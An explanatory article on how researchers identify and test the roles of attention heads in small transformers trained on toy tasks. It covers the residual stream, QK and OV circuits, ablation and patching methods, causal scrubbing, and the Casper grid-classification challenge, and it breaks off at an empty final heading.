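# Attention head roles in small transformers trained on toy classification tasks

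## How a small transformer turns a pattern into a class

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the sequence. Attention heads change these vectors by copying a weighted mix of information from some positions to another. The feed-forward parts, or multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), change them by applying a nonlinear function at each position separately. To study what single heads do, researchers often train very small transformers, with one layer or a few, to classify simple inputs such as pairs of numbers on a grid or strings of brackets that may or may not balance. In a model that small, they can propose a role for a head, meaning a job that this head does and the others do not, and then test the proposal.

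### What each position holds before attention

The model receives its input as tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list. Suppose each input has three tokens, [x, y, marker], where x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 112 and the marker never changes. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used this format with an equals sign as the marker. Its one-layer model had to give the remainder of x + y after division by 113, so it sorted 12,769 possible inputs into 113 classes. Researchers have since proposed two competing explanations for another model, the grid model, which uses the same format but has only two classes.

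An embedding matrix, W_E, holds one row of learned numbers for each token, with 128 numbers per row in the addition model. The model embeds a token by looking up its row. Before training, the rows for 20 and 21 have no more in common than the rows for 20 and 90, so the model has to learn any notion of size or order. The model adds a second learned vector, the positional embedding, to each row it looks up. This vector depends only on the token's place in the sequence. Without it, the third position would end up with the same vector for [40, 7] as for [7, 40], because attention would add up the same two rows with the same two weights.

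The residual stream starts as the sum of the two embeddings. It is the running vector at each position, to which every head and MLP adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out this description, along with much of the notation still in use. In its terms, a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by a matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds its result. Earlier contents therefore stay in place unless a later component adds something that cancels them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens the stream to a shared memory.

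A one-layer model offers three points at which to inspect the stream:

- resid_pre, before attention;
- resid_mid, after the heads have written and before the MLP reads (the post-attention residual stream);
- resid_post, after the MLP has written.

The names come from TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting transformers. Its documentation page *TransformerBridge Model Structure* now lists them as legacy aliases for newer names, but the 2023 analyses of the grid model use the old ones.

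### Why the output position starts empty

The model gives its answer at the marker's position, called the output position, and training penalises errors only there. Before attention, resid_pre at this position is the marker's embedding plus the positional embedding for the third position. Both are the same for all 12,769 inputs, so resid_pre there contains no information about x or y. The MLP can't add any, because it works on one position at a time. A one-layer model without attention would therefore give the same answer to every input.

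Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, and in a typical language model each position can read only from itself and earlier positions. The marker comes last, so its position can read both numbers. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* (Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, 2023) therefore treats resid_mid as the first non-trivial state at the grid model's output position. This state is the natural place for a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a model's internal vectors.

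"Empty" here means that the vector carries no information about the inputs x and y. It is still a nonzero constant, and the model can depend on it. In the addition model, Nanda and colleagues measured a loss (the penalty for wrong or unsure answers) of about 0.00000024, compared with about 4.7 for uniform guessing among 113 classes. Setting the heads' outputs to zero raised the loss to 24.3, which fits the argument above. But deleting the path that carries resid_pre past the heads raised it to 19.1, although that path carries only a constant at the output position. This is probably because the MLP's weights developed with the constant always present, so it works like a built-in offset, and removing it pushes every input to the MLP outside the range that occurred in training.

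### Where a head reads and what it writes

Write r_x, r_y and r_m for the vectors at the three positions before attention. A head first computes a score for each position j, as seen from the output position:

score_j = (r_m W_Q) · (r_j W_K) / √d_h

W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices, the dot stands for the dot product, and d_h is the head's internal width, 32 in the addition model. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which gives the attention pattern, a set of positive weights that sum to one:

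A = softmax(scores)

W_Q and W_K together make up the QK circuit, which settles where the head reads. A second pair, the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O, makes up the OV circuit, which settles what the head writes once it has read:

head output = A_x r_x W_V W_O + A_y r_y W_V W_O + A_m r_m W_V W_O

In the addition model, W_V maps 128 numbers to 32 and W_O maps those 32 back to 128, so one head can pass on at most 32 independent dimensions of its input.

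The constant marker makes the QK circuit unusually simple. The query r_m W_Q is the same for every input, and the score for a number in a given place is therefore a lookup table with one entry for each of the 113 values. Nanda and colleagues also found that the output position gave only 0.1% to 0.4% of its attention to itself, and that removing this share did no harm. What remains is a choice between two positions, in which the weight on x depends only on the difference between two table entries:

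A_x = 1 / (1 + e^−(score_x − score_y))

A difference of 2.2 puts a weight of 0.9 on x, and a difference of −0.4 puts 0.4 there.

To see how attention weights affect a head's output, suppose that two heads each have an OV circuit that writes a number token's value along a single direction of the residual stream. The first head gives x a weight of 0.9 and y a weight of 0.1, while the second gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6. For x = 20 and y = 70, the first head writes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 70 = 25, and the second writes 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 50.

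| Input (x, y) | Head with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Head with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 70) | 25 | 50 |
| (25, 25) | 25 | 25 |
| (70, 20) | 65 | 40 |

The information at the output position after attention depends on the weights and on the directions in which the heads write. The first head writes 25 for both (20, 70) and (25, 25), so its output alone can't distinguish them, but the second head writes a different value for each. If the heads write along different directions, resid_mid for (20, 70) contains both 25 and 50, which together determine that x is 20 and y is 70. If they write along the same direction, it contains only the sum, 75, which (27, 57) also produces.

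A real head writes along many directions at once, but one feature of the example carries over: a single head applies the same OV circuit to x as to y. Different treatment of the two numbers has to come from the weights and from having several heads. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn put this in a formula for the case where each head's attention pattern stays constant at its average over the dataset:

resid_mid = constant + W_A x + W_B y

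Here x and y are the tokens. W_A applies each head's OV circuit to the token's embedding, weights the result by that head's average attention to the first position, and sums over heads. W_B is the same sum with the weights for the second position. If every head split its attention between the two positions in the same proportion, W_A and W_B would be multiples of each other, and the output position would receive x and y through the same map, up to scale.

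If the attention weights were constant, the whole step would be linear. But they change with x and y, so a head's output contains products of a weight that depends on both numbers and a vector that depends on one of them. To separate these two effects, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once to record the attention patterns, then running it again with those patterns frozen. The first run isolates the QK circuits, and in the second the heads' output is a linear function of the tokens.

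The OV circuit is harder to study than the QK circuit. A plot of the attention pattern shows where a head reads, but the OV circuit produces a dense vector whose coordinates need not match anything a person could name. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls it the opaque half of attention for that reason. Inferring a head's role from its pattern alone leaves out the size of the vectors that the attention weights multiply, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5.

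### Why head outputs add up, and where the adding stops

Textbook descriptions of attention place the heads' results side by side in one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as cutting the large matrix into one block per head, multiplying each result by its own block and adding the products. Hence

resid_mid = resid_pre + the sum of the head outputs

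The equation is exact, and within a layer no head's output depends on another's. Researchers can therefore study heads individually. They can compute one head's contribution, remove it, or replace it with its value from a different input, and know exactly how resid_mid changes.

The last steps of the model are

resid_post = resid_mid + MLP(resid_mid)

and a multiplication of resid_post by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which gives one score, or logit, per class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. Many transformers also rescale the stream before each component reads it, which complicates the bookkeeping, but neither the addition model nor the grid model does.

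The heads' contributions stop being additive at the MLP. Each MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of resid_mid and, in these models, replaces negative results with zero. For example, a neuron might subtract 1 from the total that two heads write in its direction. If each head writes 1, the neuron outputs 1, but removing either head reduces the output to 0, so the result can't be divided into a separate contribution from each head. How much this matters depends on how much of the answer passes through the MLP. In the addition model, nearly all of it does, and accuracy did not change when Nanda and colleagues removed the path that carries resid_mid around the MLP. Adding up what each head sends straight to the logits would therefore explain very little in that model. Redundancy is also a problem, because a head may show no weight for a job that another head already does, as Elhage and colleagues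 note.

The separate roles of attention and the MLP are easier to see in a one-head model. *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability*, a tutorial written for an AI safety course, trains one to read eight digits between 0 and 3 and return them in reverse order with 1 added to each, 3 wrapping round to 0. Reversing the digits requires moving information between positions, while adding 1 changes each digit separately. The trained model gets every held-out sequence right. Accuracy falls to 17.67% when the MLP's output weights are set to zero and to 29.19% when the head's are, against 25% for guessing, so the model clearly needs both parts. The difference between the two figures means little, because the held-out sequences are the last 5,536 in counting order and all begin with 3.

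In the tutorial's account, attention fetches the mirrored digit and the MLP adds 1, but its data don't fit this perfectly. In the attention pattern shown for one sequence, five of the eight outputs put about 0.9 or more of their attention on the correct digit, while the fifth output puts only about 0.002 there. The model has only one layer, so the correct digit can reach that position only through this head. The tiny weight may be enough, or the low weight may itself carry the information. Attention scores depend on which digit occupies a place, so a digit that receives almost no attention still changes the mixture in a way the MLP could use. The tutorial doesn't test either possibility.

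### Why researchers choose toy tasks with a known rule

Elhage and colleagues limited their 2021 analysis to models with at most two layers and no MLPs, because they thought methods should first work on the simplest models available. GPT-3, by comparison, had 96 layers, each with attention and an MLP. Classification tasks with a known labelling rule simplify the analysis further. They have few enough inputs that researchers can test a claim about a head on all of them, 12,769 for the addition model and 65,536 for the digit reverser. Because the addition model takes two numbers as input, researchers can plot any attention weight or neuron activation as a 113 by 113 image, with one pixel per pair, and see regularities by eye. They can also work out from the rule which facts about the input a correct model must carry to the output position.

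Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained to add two numbers, x and y, and take the remainder. They found that it uses trigonometry instead of applying that rule directly. The embeddings place each number on circles, as sines and cosines at five frequencies, and later parts of the model combine the angles for x and y using the trigonometric identities for sums. When they replaced the model's logits with the values this account predicts, the loss fell to about a fifth of its original value. This is strong evidence that the account covers what the model computes and leaves out mostly noise. The analysis took a great deal of manual work on one small network, and they say it would need to be automated for larger models, which solve harder tasks with more and larger circuits.

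## How researchers test whether a head has a role

Evidence that a head has a role ranges from weak, such as a plot of where the head reads, to strong, such as an experiment in which researchers replace what the head writes and correctly predict how the answer will change. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces the field's move from plots to experiments. Early studies of language models plotted attention patterns and found heads that seemed to link verbs to their objects. From 2019, other researchers found that very different patterns could lead to the same prediction, and that a token with a high attention weight could matter little to the output. An explanation can thus be plausible to a person without being faithful, which requires it to predict what happens when someone alters the model. Kadem and Zheng still value plots as a source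 of hypotheses but hold that only an intervention can confirm one.

### What patterns and weights can suggest

The easiest test is to average a head's attention pattern over the dataset. In a model with inputs [x, y, marker], a head that averages 0.9 on x is a candidate for fetching x, provided that the other heads don't also attend mostly to x. But averaging hides how attention varies between inputs. A head that always splits its attention evenly between x and y and a head that attends only to the larger number can both average about 0.5 on each, although only the second compares them. Plotting the attention weights for every pair (x, y) distinguishes the two heads.

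Elhage and colleagues saw some heads put most of their weight on a default token when no other token matched. The value vector there was small, so the heads moved very little information. To account for this, the researchers multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector at its source. In models with two or more layers, however, the vector at a position already contains information from other positions, and the correction doesn't account for that. The standard example is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence by reading the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. It can find that token only because a head in an earlier layer has copied each token's identity to the next position, and the induction head's own attention pattern doesn't show this copying.

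To learn why a head reads where it does, researchers can split its scores. Before the first layer's attention, the vector at position j is a token embedding e_j plus a positional embedding p_j. Keys are linear in that vector, so the score splits exactly into two terms, where q is the query at the output position:

score_j = q · (e_j W_K) / √d_h + q · (p_j W_K) / √d_h

The first term, the token term, depends only on the number at position j, and the second, the position term, depends only on the position. Suppose the position term is 3 higher for x than for y, while the token term varies by at most 0.2 across all numbers. Ignoring the marker, the attention weight on x then stays between 0.94 and 0.96 whatever the numbers are, so the head is positional. If the position terms are equal and the token term rises with the number, the head attends more to the larger number.

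Adding a constant to all the scores for one query doesn't change the softmax output, so only differences between scores for the same query are meaningful. Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to compare scores across queries. The grid format avoids this problem because its constant marker produces a single query, but a model that classifies bracket strings has many queries. The split is also incomplete from the second layer on, because the keys there also contain earlier heads' outputs.

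Researchers next test what the head writes by multiplying each token's embedding by W_V W_O, which gives 113 vectors for a model with 113 numbers. If these vectors lie in numerical order along one direction, the head may pass on size. If they form two clusters, it may pass on a yes-or-no property. In language models, where inputs and outputs share a vocabulary, Elhage and colleagues could also check whether a head raises the score of the token it reads. They summarized this with the eigenvalues of the full map from tokens to scores. Positive eigenvalues suggest copying, and 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model appeared to copy. They warned that all of a matrix's eigenvalues can be positive even when it lowers some tokens' own scores. On the grid, the inputs are numbers and the outputs are classes, so researchers have to find the pattern in the vectors themselves. Even a clear pattern may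 be irrelevant, because the head may give those tokens almost no attention or the MLP may not respond to the direction in which the head writes.

A head's direct contribution to the class score is closer to the model's answer. With two classes it is

contribution = h · (u_1 − u_0)

where h is the head's output at the output position, and u_1 and u_0 are the columns of W_U for the two classes. A role gains support if the contribution is high on inputs with the relevant property and low on the rest. A large contribution that hardly varies is only an offset. The formula also leaves out everything the head does through the MLP, which in Nanda and colleagues' addition model was nearly everything.

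### Replacing what a head writes

Ablation means replacing a component's activation and measuring the change in accuracy or loss. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson define the common versions by the value that takes the place of the original. If a(x) is a head's output on input x, the replacements are:

- zero ablation: 0;
- mean ablation: the average of a(x′) over the dataset;
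- resampling ablation: a(x′), for another input x′ drawn at random.

None of these values contains information about the current input. The evidence supports a role for a head if performance falls on inputs that require that role and stays about the same on other inputs.

Researchers can also fix a head's attention pattern at its average instead of replacing the head's output. The head still copies from both numbers, but in constant proportions, so this tests only whether the model needs the attention weights to change with the input. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model doesn't need them to change, although it may still need the head. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's formula for resid_mid describes a model with its attention fixed this way, and analyses of the grid model use this kind of mean ablation.

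Zero ablation can mislead because it may give later parts of the model a value they never normally receive. Suppose that head A writes 10 on every input, head B writes 0 or 1, and a neuron becomes active when the total exceeds 10.5. Zeroing A keeps the neuron inactive on every input and ruins the model's answers, even though A's output carries no information about the input. Mean and resampling ablation both leave the 10 in place and correctly show no effect. The same problem probably explains why deleting a constant did so much damage in the addition model.

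The mean can be just as unnatural. If a head writes numbers as points around a circle, their average lies near the centre, where no real output falls. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out that mean ablation of an irrelevant component can also worsen or improve a model's score, depending on the direction of the model's existing error. Suppose a model that predicts a number happens to give larger answers whenever one component is set to its mean. Mean ablation then worsens the score on data where the model already guesses too high, which makes the component look useful, and improves the score on data where the model guesses too low.

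*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling because it fits the claim researchers usually want to test. They usually mean that a component's activations carry no information relevant to the task, and seldom that the model would run unchanged without the component. Substituting a random real activation removes that information while keeping everything else about the component's usual behaviour. This is a good argument, but resampling also supplies wrong information, which may harm the model's performance more than missing information would. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that leaves the loss lowest. They report that it identified the components involved in recalling facts better than earlier methods did. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I5 — Confound Control*, an unsigned guidance page, recommends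 running all three standard ablations, since a large effect from only one may come from the replacement value.

### When two heads share a job

Mean-ablating heads one at a time, which replaces each head's output with its average, can make heads that matter look unimportant. For example, consider a model in which two heads each write the same bit b, which is 0 or 1 equally often, and the model answers 1 if their sum exceeds 1. The sum is 0 or 2, so the model always answers b correctly. If researchers mean-ablate one head, the sum becomes 0.5 or 1.5, and every answer is still right. If they mean-ablate both, the sum is always 1, and the model answers 0 on every input.

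The table gives the model's accuracy if b is 0 and 1 equally often.

| Heads replaced | Zero | Mean | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Zeroing one head leaves a sum of 0 or 1, which never exceeds the threshold of 1, so the model never answers 1 and each head looks indispensable. Resampling one head causes an error only when b is 1 and the replacement is 0, which happens a quarter of the time. These differences depend on the threshold as well as on the heads. With a threshold of 0.75, zeroing one head would cause no errors.

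Kadem and Zheng point out that removing either of two redundant components may have a small effect while removing both has a large one. Some researchers still infer that a head is unimportant because removing it has a small effect. In *HydraHead*, a paper on a new attention design, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a component dispensable if replacing its activation changes the output negligibly. In the mean-ablation column above, each head meets that definition on its own, but the pair does not.

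One remedy is to ablate heads in groups. A layer of eight heads has 28 pairs and 256 subsets, so testing every subset on all 12,769 inputs of a 113 by 113 grid takes about 3.3 million runs of a very small network. That is practical for zero or mean ablation, but a language model with hundreds of heads has far too many subsets to test. Measuring loss as well as accuracy also helps. If the class scores depend on how far the sum lies from the threshold, mean-ablating one head reduces that distance from 1 to 0.5, and the loss can rise even though no answer changes.

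Another remedy is to ablate all heads except one. If the model still classifies well, that head is enough when the others supply only constants. In the example, each head passes this test. However, the test can miss heads that cooperate. If one head transmits x and another transmits y, each has a clear role, but neither alone can support a decision that needs both numbers. Researchers therefore often keep a group of heads instead. In the GPT-2 study that Redwood Research describes, the investigators mean-ablated everything outside the group of components they thought produced a behaviour, then checked whether the behaviour remained.

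In a one-layer model, removing one head doesn't change the output of the others. In deeper models, removing a head changes the input to later heads, which may change their output. A small effect from ablation in these models can mean that the head contributed little, that another head already had the same function, or that another head compensated for the removal.

The opposite mistake is to infer a job from a large effect. The earlier pair of heads, which mix x and y in different proportions, shows why this fails if they write along different directions:

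h_1 = 0.9x + 0.1y and h_2 = 0.4x + 0.6y

The MLP can recover x as 1.2h_1 − 0.2h_2, and y as 1.8h_2 − 0.8h_1. If either head is missing, it can't recover either number exactly. So both heads matter, but neither has the job of passing on just x or just y, and there may be no better description of them than the two formulas. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give two reasons to expect such cases in real models: one head can serve several unrelated functions, and one piece of information can be spread over several heads. They also doubt that single heads are the natural parts of a network.

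### Swapping in the activation from a chosen input

Unlike random resampling, which changes everything about the donor input at once, activation patching uses a chosen pair of inputs, such as (20, 70) and (20, 30), which differ only in y. If the two belong to different classes, researchers can run the model on one input, replace a head's output with its output from the other, and measure how much the answer changes. Because only y differs, any change shows that the head's output depends on y in a way that affects the answer.

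A common measure is the logit difference, the score of the clean input's correct class minus the score of the other class. Mechanistic Validity's *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* gives the normalised form for a run on the "corrupted" input with one activation taken from the "clean" input:

patching score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the inserted activation changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Tan and colleagues patch in the other direction, inserting the corrupted activation into a clean run and measuring the loss of the correct answer. The two directions can give different results. In the two-head example, inserting one head's output from an input with b = 1 into a run with b = 0 gives a sum of 1, and the model still answers 0, so the head appears irrelevant. Inserting its output from an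 input with b = 0 into a run with b = 1 also gives a sum of 1, but the answer changes from 1 to 0, so the same head appears essential. Reports of patching results should therefore state the direction.

Patching results also depend on the chosen pairs. A head may pass on y only when x is small, and a test that uses only pairs with large x would miss this. A high score also doesn't establish that the head is unique, because patching another head might have the same effect. To see which route carries a head's effect, researchers can restrict the swap to one route, a technique called path patching. In a one-layer model, they can send the donor's head output to the MLP and keep the original output on the direct route to the class scores, or do the reverse.

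### Testing the content of the job

Chan and colleagues point out that ablation is better at showing which components matter than at showing what information they process. Redwood Research's method, causal scrubbing, tests explanations of what the components process. The researcher writes the explanation as a small graph of steps and matches each step to a part of the model. The explanation then allows two kinds of swap. An activation that supposedly represents some feature can be replaced with the same component's activation on any input with the same value of that feature. An activation that supposedly doesn't matter can be replaced with one from any input. The algorithm starts at the output, works back towards the input, and makes as many of these swaps as it can in a single run.

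To test the claim that head A passes on only whether x is greater than 56, a researcher can replace A's output on the input (70, 20) with its output on (90, 5), or on any other input with x above 56. If the model also uses the exact value of x or something about y from A's output, these swaps will make its answers worse. Plain ablation would show only that A affects the answers, not what information it passes on.

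The usual score compares three losses:

loss recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random) × 100%

L_model is the intact model's loss, and L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps. L_random is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs, which removes their connection with the correct labels. A score of 100% means that the swaps did not change the average loss, and 0% means that they raised it to L_random. The score can also fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

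The percentage of loss recovered can make an explanation look better than it is. Shuffling a confident model's outputs often gives the wrong class a high probability, which makes L_random large. If L_model is 0.01, L_random is 4.01 and L_scrubbed is 1.01, the explanation recovers 75% of the loss. But with two equally common classes, always giving each a probability of one half results in a loss of only 0.69. The explanation of the bracket classifier had this problem, with a scrubbed loss higher than that of a constant guess.

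A vague explanation also scores well, because it permits few swaps. The claim that the whole model computes the correct answer allows swaps only between inputs with the same answer, so an accurate model will recover almost all of its performance. The score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how detailed the explanation is, and Redwood Research suggests starting with a broad claim and checking the score as the claim becomes more specific. The choice of donor inputs also affects how specific the claim is. If two heads supposedly don't matter, taking their replacements from two different inputs tests a stronger claim than taking both from one input, because it breaks the heads' usual relation.

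Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't eliminate every false explanation. The method compares average losses, so a swap that hurts some answers and helps others may go undetected. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* also objected that scrubbing can't separate two explanations with the same inputs and outputs. A reply under the post pointed out that this holds only for explanations that leave out the intermediate steps. An explanation that divides quicksort, a sorting procedure, into separate steps will fail on a model that actually uses merge sort, which produces the same results through different steps. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network.

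### A minimum standard for claiming a role

Researchers have not agreed on a single test. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods, found that most interpretability studies use ad-hoc evaluations, which makes their results hard to compare. In Sharkey and colleagues' account, researchers break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the description. For a head in a small classifier, a reasonable minimum is to state the head's job, make a prediction that could fail, test that prediction with an intervention, and compare the head with the other heads.

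Suppose the claim is that head A passes on y and that the model uses nothing A supplies about x. If so, replacing A's output with its output from another input with the same y should leave the class scores almost unchanged, and using its output from an input with a different y should move them towards the class that the new y calls for. On a small grid, researchers can test this on a large sample of input pairs and report the loss as well as accuracy. An attention plot showing that A reads from y's position would fit the claim, but researchers would still need to run these tests.

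The comparison requires researchers to repeat the same exchanges on each of the other heads and to ablate groups of heads that include A. Without this comparison, they can easily credit components that contribute little. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal statistical tests to published circuits (groups of components that supposedly perform a task together). In two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit reproduced the full model. If another head responds to the exchanges just as A does, the claim should name both heads.

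## The grid task and the heads that carry its two inputs

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published a small transformer trained on a secret labelling rule he had invented, and challenged others to work out the rule. This grid model sorts each input [x, y, marker] into class 0 or class 1. It has one layer with eight attention heads, a residual stream of 128 dimensions and an MLP of 1,024 neurons. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 (x, y) pairs. The first disagreement about the model is over whether its attention does anything interesting.

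### A task that the explainers did not choose

Researchers who explain small models usually pick the task themselves, as Nanda and colleagues did with addition. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper argued that this makes the methods look better than they are, because people choose problems their methods can already solve. He designed his challenge to remove that choice. He conceded that the task was still a toy, and he expected it to remain unsolved for longer than it did.

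Casper also released a model that had not learned its rule perfectly, on the grounds that real models seldom learn a tidy program. The model's procedure could therefore differ from the rule Casper wrote, and a solver might find one without the other. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the model sorts most pairs, but argued that nobody could recover the rule from its weights, because the model had mostly memorised its training pairs and interpolated between them. Although Casper had asked for the rule, he accepted their answer, marked the challenge as solved with an asterisk, and published the rule.

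The format is still in use. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* publishes a new small network most months for others to reverse-engineer, but its puzzles state the task, so solvers only have to work out how the model does it.

### The labelling rule, row by row

The rule keeps a running total, which starts at 0:

1. If x² < 200√y, add 3.
2. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
3. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, take its remainder after division by 8, add that remainder and subtract 5.
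4. If y < 133 − x and the total is now below −3, add 5.5.
5. A negative total means class 0, and any other total means class 1.

When x = 40, the third step gives the same result for every y because it doesn't involve y. 40^1.5 is about 252.98, the remainder of 252 after division by 8 is 4, and the step contributes −1. At y = 64, the first inequality compares 1,600 with 200 × 8 = 1,600 and is false. The second compares 4,096 with about 3,795 and is also false. The total is therefore −1, which is class 0. At y = 65, the right-hand side of the first inequality rises to about 1,612, so the inequality becomes true and the total rises to 2, which is class 1. For y up to 61, the second inequality is true and the total is −3, which is still class 0. The fourth step never applies in this row because it requires a total below −3, and the lowest total is −3. Row 40 is therefore class 0 from y = 0 to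 64 and class 1 from y = 65 to 112.

The neighbouring rows look quite different, as applying the rule to them shows.

| x | Remainder in step 3 | Contribution of step 3 | Values of y in class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 3 | −2 | 0–57 and 62–112 |
| 40 | 4 | −1 | 65–112 |
| 41 | 6 | 1 | 62–112 |
| 42 | 0 | −5 | 63–77 |

At y = 20, moving from x = 39 to x = 40 changes the class, but in the row x = 40 the class stays the same for every y up to 64. Mistaking x for its neighbour can therefore make the model misclassify most of a row, while an error of one or two in y matters only near a class change, and no row has more than two of those. The rule makes it important to bring x to the output position exactly, while a rough value of y is usually enough. If the model carries x more precisely than y, that does not necessarily reflect a defect in attention.

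In *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, Rick Goldstein sorted the rows by their pattern of classes. A row can be all one class, change class once, or change twice. Either class can come first, so there are six patterns. Row 111 is class 0 throughout, row 40 changes once, and row 42 changes twice.

### How often the model is wrong, and where

Casper reported that the model was 97.27% accurate on the half of the pairs he had held back from training, while Heimersheim and Hobbhahn reported 98.6% on the full grid. The two figures are consistent if the model is nearly perfect on its training half, since the average of 100% and 97.27% is 98.6%. A reader who ran the model separately found 99.7% on the training pairs and 97.5% on the others, which also average 98.6%. By these figures, the model misclassifies somewhat fewer than 200 pairs, most of which it never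 saw in training.

Casper observed that the model's errors seemed to fall only near the two curved boundaries, where x² = 200√y and where y² = 600√x. The model had learned the irregular horizontal stripes very well; these come from the remainder in the third step. After Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's solution, Casper listed the reason for this pattern as an open problem. Goldstein added that the model makes no mistakes in rows of a single class, some in rows where the class changes once, and generally more in rows where it changes twice.

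An imprecise y would produce this ordering. If the model could place y only to within 3, it would risk errors in row 40 for only a few values around 64 and 65. Row 42 has two changes and about twice as many values at risk, and row 111 has none. Goldstein proposed this explanation, but two facts suggest it is incomplete.

On the reader's figures, the error rate is about eight times higher on pairs outside the training half than on pairs inside it. If Casper chose that half at random, then at each change of class there are on average two unseen pairs between the last training pair of one class and the first training pair of the other. The row's own training pairs don't determine where in that gap the class changes, so the model would make some mistakes there even if y reached the output position perfectly.

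The other is the straight boundary in the fourth step. In row 98, for example, the class changes from 1 to 0 between y = 34 and y = 35 because y stops being less than 133 − 98. A blurred y should cause errors along this line too, but Casper saw errors only near the curves. Goldstein (2023), in *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, tested the idea on a transformer whose weights he set by hand to follow the rule exactly. When he added random noise to its representation of y, errors appeared near the boundaries. Many resembled the trained model's errors, but those in one area clearly did not, and he called the comparison unscientific and the result mixed.

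### Where each head attends

Goldstein looked separately at the position and token terms of the heads' scores. For each of the eight heads, he subtracted x's position term from y's. The difference is negative for seven heads, so position alone favours x in those heads. It is below −11 for heads 0, 1 and 5. Position favours y only in head 2, where the difference is 4.2.

How unevenly the heads split their attention depends on whether these scores already include the usual division by the square root of the head width. If they do, y gets less than 0.002% of the weight that the two numbers share in head 0, where the difference is −11, and about 99% in head 2, where it is 4.2. If they don't, and the eight heads split the 128 dimensions evenly into 16 each, as is normal, the scores are four times too large, and y gets about 6% in head 0 and 74% in head 2. The order of the heads is the same in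 both cases.

In the token terms of heads 2 and 4, the score rises somewhat with the size of the number, while in the other heads it varies irregularly from one number to the next. Heads 0, 1 and 5 closely resemble one another. Goldstein also plotted the actual attention weights over the grid. The weights of heads 2 and 4 differed more than those of the other heads, and head 2 gave y more attention than any other head did.

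On this evidence, head 2 is the natural candidate for bringing y to the output position, and heads 0, 1 and 5 are candidates for bringing x. Head 4 is harder to classify because its token term resembles head 2's, but on position it favours x by 3.8, more than heads 3 and 6 do.

### What happens when attention stops varying

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn looked for patterns in the heads' attention, saw none, and then fixed every head's attention pattern at its average over the dataset. The altered model gave the same answer as the original on 92.9% of pairs. This high figure surprised them, and they concluded that the model barely uses attention.

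"Barely uses" overstates the result, because a head with a fixed pattern still copies from x and y. An accuracy of 92.9% also means about 907 wrong pairs, roughly five times as many as the original model gets wrong.

Most of those changes turned correct answers into wrong ones. About 830 correct answers became wrong, and about 75 wrong answers became right, which lowered accuracy from 98.6% of pairs in the original model to 92.7% in the fixed model. The counts can be calculated from the two accuracies and the share of answers that changed because, with only two classes, every changed answer either creates an error or removes one.

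Goldstein got the same 92.9%, then repeated the experiment for each head in turn, letting that head's attention vary while the other seven stayed fixed. The last column below is the share of the lost 7.1 points that each version restores. For head 2, this is (97.1 − 92.9) / 7.1, or 59%.

| Head left free | Position score, y minus x | Agreement with the original model | Share of loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|
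| None | – | 92.9% | – |
| 0 | −11.0 | 93.0% | 1% |
| 1 | −11.9 | 93.0% | 1% |
| 2 | 4.2 | 97.1% | 59% |
| 3 | −2.9 | 92.9% | 0% |
| 4 | −3.8 | 95.4% | 35% |
| 5 | −11.8 | 93.0% | 1% |
| 6 | −2.0 | 92.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −6.2 | 93.3% | 6% |
| 2 and 4 | – | 98.9% | 85% |

Nearly all of the effect comes from two heads. Their separate shares add up to 94%, and together they restore 85%, so they mostly repair different pairs. With both free, the answer still differs from the original model's on only about 140 pairs.

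A position score predicts these results poorly. Heads 3 and 6 lean less towards x than head 4 does, yet freeing them restores nothing. Heads 2 and 4 share a token term that rises with the number, which is a property of how their attention varies.

Heads 0, 1 and 5 could be indispensable for carrying x and still score only 1% in this test. If a head attends to x almost regardless of the input, its average attention pattern is nearly the same as its actual pattern, so fixing the pattern at its average changes almost nothing. Finding out whether these heads matter would require replacing their outputs.

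### Noise or a signal about y

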